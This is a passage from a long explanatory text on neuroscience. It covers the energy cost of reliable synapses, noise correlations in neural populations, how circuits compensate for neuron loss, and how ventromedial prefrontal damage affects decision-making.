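A network experiment supports this objection. Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, trained artificial networks to recognize handwritten digits with synapses that fail at random, and used average synaptic strength to measure energy use. When every synapse had the same fixed release probability, the network needed more energy than one with perfectly reliable synapses to extract the same information. It needed considerably less when training could adjust each synapse's release probability separately. A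 few synapses then became highly reliable while the rest failed most of the time, and removing the unreliable ones first did less harm than removing synapses in random order. The benefit seems to have come from concentrating strength and reliability on the synapses that mattered.

Whether failure itself saves energy depends on what it takes to make release more reliable.

### Four ways to steady a synapse

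In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) worked out how four biological costs would grow if a synapse became less noisy while its average strength stayed the same.

Neurons can reduce noise by raising the release probability, *p*. Calcium ions that flow in with each spike trigger release, and the cell must then pump them out. The odds of release, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow as roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration. Halving the noise means quadrupling the odds, for instance from *p* = 0.5 to *p* = 0.8, which takes only about 1.4 times as much calcium.

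The alternative is to divide the same amount of transmitter among more vesicles. Suppose eight vesicles, each half as wide, replace every large one. The variance falls eightfold. The total membrane area doubles, and so does the energy for maintaining it. Vesicles sit along filaments of a protein called actin, and the length of filament they need grows fourfold. The energy for moving vesicles to their release sites is proportional to their number, so it grows eightfold.

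| What takes more energy | Cost grows as | To halve the noise | To cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out calcium | σ^(−1/2) | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Vesicle membrane | σ^(−2/3) | 1.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Actin filaments | σ^(−4/3) | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| Moving vesicles | σ^(−2) | 4 times | 100 times |

These are growth rates, so the size of each increase also depends on how much energy the process uses to begin with. In the budget by Howarth and colleagues, everything on the releasing side except recycling uses 5% of signaling energy. Even if all of that were spent on calcium, halving a synapse's noise through calcium would add only about 2% to the total. Either the budget misses much of the energy used in release, or making single synapses more reliable takes little energy and brains have some other reason not to do it.

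To find out what such costs would do to a whole network, Malkin and colleagues also trained small artificial networks on handwritten digits. Each weight took a new random value every time the network used it, with mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ*, and training adjusted both numbers. The training objective combined classification errors, a penalty on large weights, and a reliability cost

$$c\sum_i \sigma_i^{-\rho}$$

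where *ρ* is one of the four exponents (½, ⅔, 4/3 or 2) and *c* sets how much reliability costs. As *c* rose, the weights became noisier and accuracy fell, whichever exponent they used.

For the same reliability cost, networks were considerably more accurate when each weight could have its own noise level than when all weights shared one. Training reduced the noise most in weights where a small change would cause many errors, and left the others noisy. Similar patterns appear in recordings from visual cortex, where synapses that receive more spikes vary less, and synapses that release transmitter more reliably change less during learning. But a rival theory, in which a synapse's variability represents uncertainty about its correct strength, predicts the same patterns. The size of the tradeoff in a real brain is also unknown, because nobody has measured *c* in a living synapse.

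Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, then looked for the tradeoff in five published sets of recordings from the visual cortex and hippocampus of synapses before and after they changed strength. The cost formula that worked best had one term for calcium and another for the number of vesicles:

$$E = \beta\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/4} + (1-\beta)\,n$$

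where *β* sets the relative importance of the two terms. The signal-to-noise ratio *μ*²/*σ*² equals *n* times the odds of release. A synapse gets the highest ratio for its energy if four fifths goes on calcium and one fifth on vesicles. Then *n* grows in proportion to *E* and the odds grow as *E*⁴, so the ratio grows as *E*⁵. On this law, cutting a synapse's noise tenfold takes only 2.5 times the energy.

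The recorded synapses clustered close to this limit. But Malkin and colleagues inferred the energy, in arbitrary units, from the size and variability of the responses and did not measure ATP. The fifth power follows from the form of the two cost terms, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

### Information per unit of energy

Measuring a synapse's efficiency directly requires knowing how much information gets through it and how much energy this uses. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, Harris, Jolivet and colleagues (2015) measured the information and calculated the energy from electrical currents. They studied the synapses through which nerve fibers from the eye drive neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals to the visual cortex.

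Researchers stimulated the fibers leading to relay neurons in slices of rat brain, using spike trains that others had recorded from retinas during natural scenes. The trains averaged 19 spikes a second and carried 94 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The relay neurons fired about four times a second and passed on 18 bits a second. Of the arriving spikes, 19% produced a spike in the relay neuron.

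Harris and colleagues then recorded each synapse's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through its receptors. They used a computer to control the current into the cell, imitating the same synapse at between a tenth and twelve times its natural strength. Stronger synapses transmitted up to four times as much information. But the energy needed to pump out sodium grew almost in proportion to strength, and at twelve times the natural strength the synapse transmitted less than half as much information per ATP molecule. Weaker synapses were also less efficient. Across ten cells, the most efficient strength averaged 0.90 times the natural one, with a standard error of 0.10.

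*Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (Harris, Engl and colleagues, 2019) found a similar optimum at the next synapse along the pathway, between the thalamus and the visual cortex.

The match is only approximate. In one of the ten cells, efficiency peaked at nine times the natural strength. Including the energy for the relay neuron's own spikes lowered the average optimum to 0.75 times the natural strength, which is not clearly different from 1 in a sample of ten cells. The calculation also omits the energy neurons use even when silent. Counting it would favor stronger synapses, because they transmit more information for the same resting energy.

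In *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (2026), Stone derived the shape of the efficiency curve from the fifth-power law. By Shannon's formula, a noisy channel with signal-to-noise ratio *S* can carry ½ log₂(1 + *S*) bits per use. Let *G* be a synapse's conductance relative to its natural value. If energy use is proportional to *G*, then *S* = *bG*⁵ for some constant *b*, and efficiency as a percentage of its natural value is

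$$\varepsilon(G) = 100 \times \frac{\log_2(1 + bG^5)}{G\,\log_2(1+b)}$$

In a weak synapse, the fifth power makes the signal tiny relative to the noise. In a strong one, the logarithm makes information grow slowly while energy use rises in proportion to *G*. Requiring the peak to be at *G* = 1 fixes *b* at 142.3, so Stone didn't fit it to the curve.

With no other adjustment, the formula accounts for 77% of the variation in the efficiencies that Harris and colleagues measured in 2015. At three times the natural conductance, it predicts an efficiency of 70%, and they measured 73%. At three quarters of the natural conductance, it predicts 95%, but they measured only 65%. The model assumes the location of the peak, so the evidence for the model comes from how efficiency falls on either side.

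Stone's formula also implies that a synapse at its natural strength conveys 3.58 bits per arriving spike. Stone compares this with a published measurement of 3.6 bits per spike, but Harris and colleagues describe that figure as the information in each spike a relay neuron sends out. Their own figure was 4.7 bits per outgoing spike. Since most arriving spikes produced no output, the relay neuron's output carried only about one bit per arriving spike.

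### Mice on short rations

All these experiments and models vary synapses artificially, but the brain also changes its own synapses when food is scarce. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022), Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues reduced the weight of male mice to 85% of normal over two to three weeks. They then let the mice eat their fill, to separate the effect of long-term scarcity from that of hunger, and recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched films and moving stripes.

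Excitatory currents, which push neurons towards firing, were 29% smaller in food-restricted mice than in well-fed mice. Padamsey and colleagues calculated that the neurons therefore used 29% less ATP to pump out the sodium that these currents let in. To check this, they blocked ATP production and tracked the remaining supply with a fluorescent sensor. It fell more slowly in the food-restricted mice. If the whole cortex changed in the same way, Howarth and colleagues' energy budget implies that its signaling would use about 15% less energy.

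The neurons still fired as often as before because other changes made them easier to excite. Their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold, and their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more. But these changes also amplified random voltage fluctuations, and small inputs that should have had no effect set off spikes more often.

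Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to stripes at one particular angle, a property called orientation tuning. In the food-restricted mice, the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% broader, so each spike carried less information about the angle of the stripes. Very different film scenes still produced clearly distinct patterns of activity, but similar scenes were harder to tell apart from the recordings.

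The mice's vision was impaired in the same limited way. They had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. Food-restricted mice did as well as the others when the stripes' angles differed by 10 degrees, but worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, both groups did poorly, with no clear difference between them.

When Padamsey and colleagues gave food-restricted mice leptin, a hormone that fat tissue produces, the mice's orientation tuning returned to normal within ten days. The brain apparently adjusts its precision in response to a signal about the body's energy reserves, so a shortage of fuel doesn't fully explain the lost precision.

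The experiment doesn't establish a general rule for how much energy a given gain in precision requires. The neurons saved energy at synapses, but the extra variability probably came from ion channels inside the receiving neurons. It didn't come from synaptic failure, which showed no sign of change.

### Averaging over many neurons

The brain can average over many neurons instead of making each one more precise. With *N* independent neurons, each with error *σ*, the error of the average falls only as *σ*/√*N*. If *σ* is 0.5, reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 neurons and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000. Energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons. Grid codes do much better, but only because their neurons encode different things.

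Real neurons also share some of their noise. Two neurons that receive input from the same unreliable cell will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two neurons, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Adding up *N* errors gives *N* variances of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

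$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N} + \rho\right]$$

The first term shrinks as *N* grows but the second does not, so the variance never falls below *ρσ*², which is what 1/*ρ* independent neurons would achieve. At *ρ* = 0.1, a population of any size is no more precise than ten independent neurons.

| Neurons | Error if *ρ* = 0 | Error if *ρ* = 0.01 | Error if *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.218 |
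| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.158 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 neurons at *ρ* = 0.1 multiplies the energy use by about a hundred and reduces the error by only 4%.

The brain can reduce correlations, but that also takes energy. Barta and Kostal (2024), in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, simulated 1,000 neurons that responded to the same stimulus and received partly shared input. A fifth of them were inhibitory neurons, whose spikes made other neurons less likely to fire. When shared noise raised the whole group's firing, the inhibitory neurons fired more and lowered it again, which weakened the correlations. Because of this inhibition, the group needed stronger input to fire at the same rate, which used more ATP.

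When the neurons shared much of their input, inhibition increased the information the network transmitted per ATP molecule, even after accounting for the energy inhibition used. When they shared very little, stronger feedback could make the total activity noisier because it made individual neurons more variable.

### How much shared noise matters

Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome made the classic measurement in 1994, when they recorded from pairs of neurons in a part of the monkey visual cortex that responds to motion. The average correlation was about 0.12. They concluded that averaging over more than about 100 such neurons would bring little further benefit. This matches the formula, which puts the error of 100 neurons within 4% of the limit at *ρ* = 0.12. That limit would help explain why a monkey judging the direction of moving dots is often not much better than one of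 its own neurons.

Neurons also share signals in much smaller brains. Hokto Kazama and Rachel Wilson recorded from pairs of neurons in the fruit fly's smell system and found that many pairs carried highly redundant signals, according to Harvard Medical School. The neurons send these signals to two higher brain regions. In one, the signals converge on the same cells, which may use the agreement between them to tell a faint odor from electrical noise. In the other, they go to separate destinations, so the duplication may just deliver the same information to several places. Wilson called such redundancy "a tradeoff between efficiency and robustness".

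The formula assumes that the brain takes a plain average of neurons that all respond alike, and both assumptions can fail. Suppose one neuron fires more when a dot moves left, another fires more when it moves right, and they share the same noise. Subtracting one neuron's response from the other's removes the shared noise and keeps the signal.

In 2014, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues worked out which correlations no such trick can remove. Only noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus limits the information in a large group of neurons. If random errors in the eye make a line seem tilted by one degree, every neuron in the visual cortex will respond as though the line were tilted, and combining their responses cannot reveal the mistake. Noise of this kind can be a tiny part of the total and still set the limit, so the average correlation between pairs of neurons is a poor guide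 to it.

Testing the theory requires recording from very many neurons at once. Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) imaged the visual cortex of awake mice and found that shared noise limited the information in groups of about 800 to 1,300 neurons. Around 90% of the noise fluctuations were harmless. The harmful ones were much weaker but consistent with the limits of mouse vision.

Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2021) concluded instead that a mouse's perception is limited by how later brain areas use signals from the visual cortex, not by noise in the visual cortex itself. They recorded up to 50,000 neurons there and found that the neurons' combined activity was precise enough to distinguish angles only 0.35 degrees apart, almost a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioral tests.

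The two results disagree mainly about what limits perception. The threshold of 0.35 degrees suggests that any ceiling on precision is far above what a mouse uses, but it doesn't show that precision would keep improving with more neurons.

If a group of neurons is near such a ceiling, adding more or losing some has little effect on the error of its average. With *σ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.1, halving a group from 1,000 neurons to 500 raises that error from 0.1588 to only 0.1595, provided the surviving neurons are a fair sample of the original.

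## How neural circuits keep working when neurons die

The average activity of a large group of neurons can stay precise when half of them die, but only if the total is divided by the number of survivors. If the receiving cells simply add up the spikes that reach them, losing half the senders leaves them with a signal that is steady but half the correct size. The circuit therefore has to compensate for the missing signal as well as function with slightly more noise. How hard that is depends on how many neurons die and which ones.

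### How many neurons people lose

The 9.5% decline over adult life that Walløe and colleagues report may be too high for healthy brains. It comes from counts that Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen published in 1997 without checking the tissue for signs of Alzheimer's and similar diseases. Some of the older Danes they studied may have been in the early stages of a disease that kills neurons.

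Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, counted neurons in cortex from 43 cognitively healthy people aged 25 to 87. They broke the tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stained those from neurons and counted them in small samples. Older people did not have clearly fewer neurons than younger ones, as the correlation between age and neuron count was −0.08, too weak to distinguish from zero. The frontal lobes had lost about a quarter of their other cells, mostly glia, which support and insulate neurons.

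This doesn't rule out the Danish figure. The neuron counts in the sample had a standard deviation of about 17% of the mean, and only nine of the 43 people were over 70. In such a sample, a 9.5% loss between the ages of 18 and 93 would produce a correlation of only about −0.11, which would take several hundred brains to detect. Different counting methods also give different totals. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists recent averages for the cortex that range from 10.2 billion to 21 billion neurons, a much larger gap than any likely effect of age.

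Neuron counts in very old people are also hard to interpret. Walløe and colleagues describe a comparison in which women aged 94 to 105 had as many neocortical neurons as women aged 65 to 85. The older women may have lost neurons more slowly than their peers or started with more. If having many neurons helps people live longer, those who lost the most would be missing from the oldest group, and the loss would look smaller than it was.

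Rats may lose more neurons with age. Morterá and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Age-related neuronal loss in the rat brain*, found 30% fewer neurons in the cortex at 22 months than at three months, although the oldest group had only three rats. The cortex grew heavier with age, so its size did not indicate the loss.

The evidence is consistent with healthy people losing anywhere from almost none to about a tenth of their neocortical neurons over adult life. Even a loss of a tenth, spread over 75 years, leaves circuits plenty of time to adjust. Strokes and neurodegenerative diseases kill far more neurons, often in one place, and a stroke does so within hours.

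### Making up for a lost neuron at once

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, worked out how a circuit could adjust almost immediately. They assume that cells further along read a signal *x* by adding up the firing rates of *N* neurons, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i r_i$$

Here *r_i* is the firing rate of neuron *i*, *D_i* is its weight in the readout, and *x̂* is the resulting estimate of *x*. Two neurons, each with a weight of 1 and a firing rate of 150 spikes a second, represent the value 300. If one dies and nothing else changes, the estimate drops to 150.

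The receiving cells could correct this by doubling the weight they give to the survivor, but then every area that uses the signal would have to make the same correction. If the survivor doubles its own rate instead, the estimate returns to 300 and nothing downstream needs to change. Barrett and colleagues studied this solution. They measured how well a circuit does by a loss function (a number that is smaller when the circuit does better):

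$$E = (x - \hat{x})^2 + \beta C(r)$$

The first term is the squared error of the estimate. The second penalizes the firing that produces the estimate, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. *C* is small when the neurons fire few spikes and spread them across the population.

For the two neurons, let *C* be the sum of the squared rates, *r*₁² + *r*₂². With both neurons alive, *E* is smallest when each fires at *x*/(2 + *β*). With one dead, it is smallest when the other fires at *x*/(1 + *β*). If *x* is 300 and *β* is 0.01, each neuron fires about 149 spikes a second before the loss, and the survivor fires about 297 afterwards. The estimate falls from 298.5 to 297, so the error grows from 0.5% to 1%, while *C* roughly doubles. Barrett and colleagues use the term optimal compensation for this kind of change, which keeps a damaged circuit at the lowest *E* it can still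 reach.

### Why a balanced circuit needs no relearning

A circuit could find the new rates by slowly adjusting its synapses, but Barrett and colleagues showed that the right wiring makes this unnecessary. Their starting point is a rule that a neuron should fire only if its spike would lower *E*. Leave out the cost term for simplicity. A spike from a neuron with weight *D* raises the estimate by *D*, so the spike is worth firing when

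$$(x - \hat{x})^2 > (x - \hat{x} - D)^2$$

Expanding the right-hand side turns this into

$$D(x - \hat{x}) > \frac{D^2}{2}$$

An ordinary neuron can follow this rule. The left side can be its voltage, if the signal *x* excites the neuron and the estimate *x̂* inhibits it. The right side is a constant, so it can be the neuron's firing threshold. The voltage then represents the part of the signal that the group has not yet accounted for. When a neuron's voltage reaches the threshold, it fires, which reduces the error and inhibits the other neurons so that they don't all correct it.

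In the two-neuron circuit, each neuron inhibits the other, so they take turns firing. When one dies, the survivor no longer receives that inhibition. The error builds up with only the survivor to reduce it, so the survivor reaches its threshold twice as often, without any change in synaptic strength. Barrett and colleagues predict that this adjustment takes less time than the interval between spikes.

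Neuroscientists call such a circuit balanced because inhibition follows excitation so closely that the two nearly cancel. In a larger version, excitatory neurons represent the signal and a separate group of inhibitory neurons feeds the estimate back to them. When some excitatory neurons die, the others receive less inhibition and fire more until the balance returns.

For this mechanism to work, each neuron must already inhibit every other neuron, before any of them die, by an amount that matches the overlap between their contributions. Redundancy alone isn't enough. If the two neurons had each fired at half the required rate without inhibiting one another, they would have been just as redundant, but when one died the other would have kept firing at 150 spikes a second.

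### The recovery boundary

Barrett and colleagues simulated such circuits as more neurons died. They first used a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons that represented one changing signal, then a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals at once. Each neuron in the smaller network had a weight for each signal, and these pairs of weights pointed in all directions around a circle, so different neurons covered different combinations of the two signals.

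| Network | Neurons lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, one signal | 75% of the excitatory neurons, then 75% of the inhibitory ones as well | Signal stays accurate |
| 32 neurons, two signals | 25% | Both signals stay accurate |
| 32 neurons, two signals | 50%, including every neuron with a negative weight for one signal | That signal fails whenever it is negative |
| 32 neurons, two signals | Random losses, no limit on firing rates | Tolerates losses of up to 70–80% |
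| 32 neurons, two signals | Random losses, firing limited to 80 spikes a second | Tolerates losses of up to 40–50% |

The 50% loss in the third row did so much harm because firing rates can't go below zero. A neuron with a positive weight can raise the estimate by firing, but it can't push the estimate below zero. Once every neuron with a negative weight is dead, the survivors can't represent a negative value. The other signal was largely unaffected.

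Random damage would almost never have this effect. If 16 of the 32 neurons cover the negative side, the chance that 16 random losses hit exactly those neurons is about one in 600 million.

The recovery boundary is the amount and pattern of neuron loss beyond which a circuit can no longer represent its signal. In the model, it coincides with a breakdown in the balance between excitation and inhibition. A neuron can get rid of surplus excitation by firing, but it cannot get rid of surplus inhibition. Errors in one direction then build up uncorrected.

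The last two rows of the table show that compensation also needs spare firing capacity. If the neurons are interchangeable and a fraction *f* of them die, each survivor has to fire 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Losing half the neurons doubles the rate, and losing nine tenths multiplies it by ten. A circuit whose neurons normally fire at a rate *r* and can reach at most *r*_max therefore runs out of capacity at

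$$f = 1 - \frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

Neurons that normally fire 20 spikes a second and can reach 80 could make up for losing three quarters of the group. If they normally fire 60, they could make up for losing only a quarter. Firing well below the maximum is therefore part of the overhead of this kind of fault tolerance.

Unlike graceful degradation, this kind of compensation keeps the signal accurate as neurons die, until part of it fails fairly abruptly. Before then, the only outward sign of damage is that the remaining neurons fire more, which reduces their capacity to compensate for further losses. Barrett and colleagues speculate that this is why Alzheimer's disease can go unnoticed for years, and why a stroke without symptoms might leave a person more vulnerable to later damage.

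Circuits in the cortex represent far more than two signals, so Barrett and colleagues also modeled part of the visual cortex with 288 neurons that together represented small image patches of 144 pixels. No two neurons had closely similar weights, so no neuron could simply replace another. When they silenced every neuron that preferred near-vertical edges and kept the other neurons' responses fixed, vertical edges in the image degraded badly. When the other neurons could adjust, the image recovered. In this case of degeneracy, many of the remaining neurons changed their firing, and each covered a small part of what was missing.

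### Signs of compensation in animals

Barrett and colleagues compared their models with older experiments on three kinds of animal. Goldfish have a small area in the hindbrain that keeps the eyes pointing in a fixed direction. Neurons in each half of this area represent eye positions on their own side. After researchers inactivated the left half with drugs, the fish could still hold their eyes to the right but not to the left. The model network behaves the same way after losing every neuron for one direction.

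Crickets and cockroaches sense wind direction with a handful of large neurons, each tuned to a different direction. When researchers killed one of these neurons in cockroaches, the others did not change their firing. In a model with four neurons, each covering a quarter of the circle, the survivors also keep firing as before, because none of them could fill the gap by firing more. Losing a single neuron takes this circuit past its recovery boundary.

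Researchers used GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, to silence small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Many nearby neurons then responded more strongly to the orientations or directions of movement that the silenced neurons had preferred, as the model predicts. Some responded less. No neurons did this in the model with 288 neurons, but several did in a version with 500.

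These comparisons are weak tests because all three experiments predate the theory and other researchers had explained each one differently. In the cats, the drug acted too slowly to show whether the neurons compensated instantly or through changes in their synapses. The goldfish and cockroach circuits couldn't compensate for a loss, so those results support the idea of a recovery boundary more than the mechanism of instant compensation. Barrett and colleagues leave a strict test to future experiments.

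### Repair over several days

Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, killed selected neurons in living mice and tracked the surviving neurons for more than a week. They made neurons in the auditory cortex glow when active and recorded from the same cells every few days while the mice listened to 34 short sounds.

Even before any damage, the sounds that single neurons responded to changed over time. A cell that responded to one tone might respond to another a few days later, or to nothing. But the similarities between the whole group's responses to different sounds stayed nearly constant. Noda and colleagues call this pattern of similarities a representational map. In earlier experiments, it predicted which sounds a mouse would treat as alike.

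Researchers used a laser to destroy about 34 of the most sound-responsive neurons in each of ten mice. The next day, the surviving neurons' map of sounds was noticeably weaker, but within three days it had returned to normal. In ten other mice, they destroyed the same number of neurons that had not responded to sounds, and the map stayed largely stable.

Those 34 neurons were only about 3% of the recorded cells. But just 10 to 14% of the cells responded to any of the sounds, so the laser destroyed roughly a quarter of the responsive ones. Such severe, targeted damage makes the map's quick recovery more impressive.

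After the damage, neurons that had responded to sounds tended to fall silent or respond to a narrower range of sounds. The recovery came mainly from previously unresponsive neurons, which began to respond strongly over the following days. Many of them developed preferences similar to those of the cells that had been most responsive before the damage. Most of these changes happened within about 200 micrometers of the dead neurons. Even after the map had recovered, tuning stayed narrow and neurons kept changing their responses faster than usual. The circuit had therefore recovered the same map with a different arrangement of cells, which is another case of degeneracy.

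Losing inhibitory neurons, which make up only about a tenth of the cells in this part of the cortex, did more lasting harm. When Noda and colleagues destroyed a similar number of them in six other mice, the map took more than five days to recover, and the surviving neurons continued to respond less consistently to the same sound. By contrast, the simulated network of Barrett and colleagues was unharmed by losing three quarters of its inhibitory neurons. Inhibitory neurons seem to be harder to replace in a real cortex than the model implies.

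Noda and colleagues conclude that the map stays stable because the circuit continuously changes to restore it, not because of built-in redundancy. Their results count against the idea that instant compensation is enough, since a perfectly compensating circuit wouldn't have needed three days to recover. But they don't rule it out, because the first recording came about a day after the damage, too late to capture the first seconds. The map also describes how the surviving neurons respond, and in the theory of Barrett and colleagues those responses have to change for the readout to stay the same. The mice only listened, so it isn't known whether their hearing suffered.

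Even on Noda and colleagues' interpretation, the repair needs a form of redundancy. Most neurons in the recorded area responded to none of the sounds, and some of these unresponsive neurons could take over when others died.

### A backup in the other hemisphere

Some circuits have a second copy on the other side of the brain. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait for about a second, and then lick left or right. During the wait, neural activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicted which way the mouse would lick.

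When the researchers silenced the premotor cortex of one hemisphere for part of the wait, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, because the other hemisphere had kept the plan. When they silenced both hemispheres, the neurons became active again afterwards, but the plan was lost and their activity no longer distinguished left from right. Cutting the fibers that connect the hemispheres showed that each could also maintain a plan on its own.

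This arrangement works because the two copies of the plan are separate enough that one disturbance is unlikely to hit both, but connected well enough for one to correct the other. Silencing neurons is a milder test than killing them, however, because the silenced neurons were intact and needed only the right information to resume work. If a hemisphere's premotor neurons had died, it would have no circuit in which to restore the plan. The other hemisphere might then do the job alone, but without a backup.

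### How much can be gone before anyone notices

Parkinson's disease is a well-known example of a large loss of neurons that goes unnoticed at first. It kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that supplies dopamine, a signaling chemical, to areas that help control movement. Symptoms such as tremor, stiffness and slowness appear only after many of these neurons have died.

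Estimates of how many dopamine neurons have died by the time Parkinson's symptoms begin differ widely. In 1991, Julian Fearnley and Andrew Lees counted neurons in the brains of people who had died at various stages of the disease and extrapolated back to the onset of symptoms. They estimated that 48% of the neurons in the part of the substantia nigra they studied were gone by then, and 68% in the worst-affected region. Hsiao-Chun Cheng, Christina Ulane and Robert Burke reviewed the evidence in 2010 and put the loss at only about 30% of the neurons, but at half or more of the endings that release dopamine. The often-quoted figure of 80% usually refers to the dopamine missing from the area these neurons supply, not to dead neurons.

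The estimates range from 30% to nearly 70% partly because they count different things. An axon can wither before its cell dies, so the circuit can lose much of its output while most of its cells remain. Surviving neurons may also make up for some of the loss by each releasing more dopamine, although researchers disagree about how much this delays symptoms. None of the estimates comes from counting one person's neurons before and after the disease began.

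Healthy people differ widely in how many neurons they have. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease* gives counts for 19 people without the disease, with an average age of 81. In the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem region that supplies noradrenaline to much of the brain, the counts ranged from 13,371 to 22,712. The person with the fewest neurons had 41% fewer than the person with the most, and both were cognitively healthy. A threshold expressed as a percentage of neurons lost may therefore correspond to very different numbers of surviving neurons in different people.

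The same paper reports that in Alzheimer's disease, neuron loss is already detectable during mild cognitive impairment, before dementia. So by the time dementia is diagnosed, compensation has been under strain for some time.

An even larger loss can leave a simple ability almost intact. In 2016, Anna Chambers, Daniel Polley and colleagues destroyed more than 95% of the synapses between the ear's sensory cells and the auditory nerve in adult mice. This nearly eliminated the brainstem's electrical response to sound and the reflex that makes mice jump at a loud noise, but the mice still detected tones almost as well as before. Over the following weeks, the auditory cortex amplified the weak signal until its responses were at least as strong as those of undamaged mice.

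Neurons recovered their responses to the features of sound they represent by how much they fire, but not to those that depend on the exact timing of spikes, such as the rapid changes in loudness that help people understand speech. Detecting a tone requires only some signal, which a few percent of the fibers can provide. Amplification can strengthen a faint signal but can't restore the information the missing fibers would have carried. It also amplifies noise, as it did in the visual cortex of the food-restricted mice.

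Inhibitory neurons also seem important to this recovery. In *Fast-spiking GABA circuit dynamics in the auditory cortex predict recovery*, Resnik and Polley (2017) followed individual neurons in mice for 50 days, starting before the damage to the auditory nerve. They could predict the recovery of responses to sound from how one type of inhibitory neuron adjusted in the first few days after the injury, but not from the strength of the brainstem's response to sound. Together with the slow recovery that Noda and colleagues saw after destroying inhibitory neurons, this suggests that a circuit's ability to repair itself depends heavily on a fairly small group of cells.

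### Small losses that disable

The brain tolerates damage much less well when it is concentrated in cells that have no substitutes. Different parts of the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the spinal cord, control different parts of the body. In *Asymmetric and Distant Effects of a Unilateral Lesion*, Contestabile, Colangiulo and colleagues (2018) studied nine macaque monkeys with a lesion confined to the part that controls one hand. Such a lesion impairs the hand's fine movements, which recover only partly even though other motor areas in both hemispheres change in response.

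Neurons that control the same hand lie close together, so a single lesion can destroy most of them at once. In the 32-neuron model, this corresponds to losing every neuron on one side of the circle. Keeping neurons with similar functions close to each other shortens the wiring between them but makes them more likely to fail together.

Small lesions can change how a person behaves towards other people as well as how they move. Narcolepsy may be the most extreme case of harm relative to the number of cells lost. People with this disorder fall asleep suddenly during the day and may lose control of their muscles when they laugh. Most people with its classic form have lost the great majority of the neurons that produce orexin, a chemical that helps keep the brain awake. A healthy brain has only about 70,000 of these neurons, fewer than the neocortex would lose in a day at the Danish rate.

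## Brain damage that changes conduct more than intellect

Some local brain damage has little effect on movement or memory but changes how a person makes decisions and treats other people. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose skull was pierced by an iron rod in an explosion in 1848. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Gage had been responsible and well liked before the accident. Afterwards his speech, memory and intelligence seemed unimpaired, but he no longer appeared to care about other people's feelings or his own commitments. Nobody could test Gage with modern methods, so the better evidence comes from later patients with similar injuries.

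### Good test scores and bad decisions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above and behind the eyes. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, who had lost much of this region on both sides after surgery for a brain tumor at the age of 35. Before the operation he was a successful accountant with a stable marriage. Afterwards he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt in a risky business venture and divorced twice in two years. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he performed normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

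Standard tests set clearly defined problems with a clear end, unlike daily life, so researchers designed looser tasks. The best known is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and each card wins or loses money. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but keeping an exact tally is too hard. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks. Their palms also begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad deck, which researchers can measure as a change in the skin's electrical conductance. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't show this warning response.

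Damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also lower scores on the gambling task, so a low score alone doesn't show that the ventromedial region is damaged. However, a 2012 study of 344 patients linked poor gambling mainly to ventromedial damage, and poor planning and mental control to damage higher up and to the side.

One group of patients felt less regret than healthy people after losing a gamble, but another felt a normal amount. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the lesions in the first group extended further to the side. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) even reports less biased choices after damage to the middle of the frontal lobes. But 16 of its 17 patients had damage on one side only, and the one with damage on both sides had developed personality disturbances.

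### Changed moral judgments

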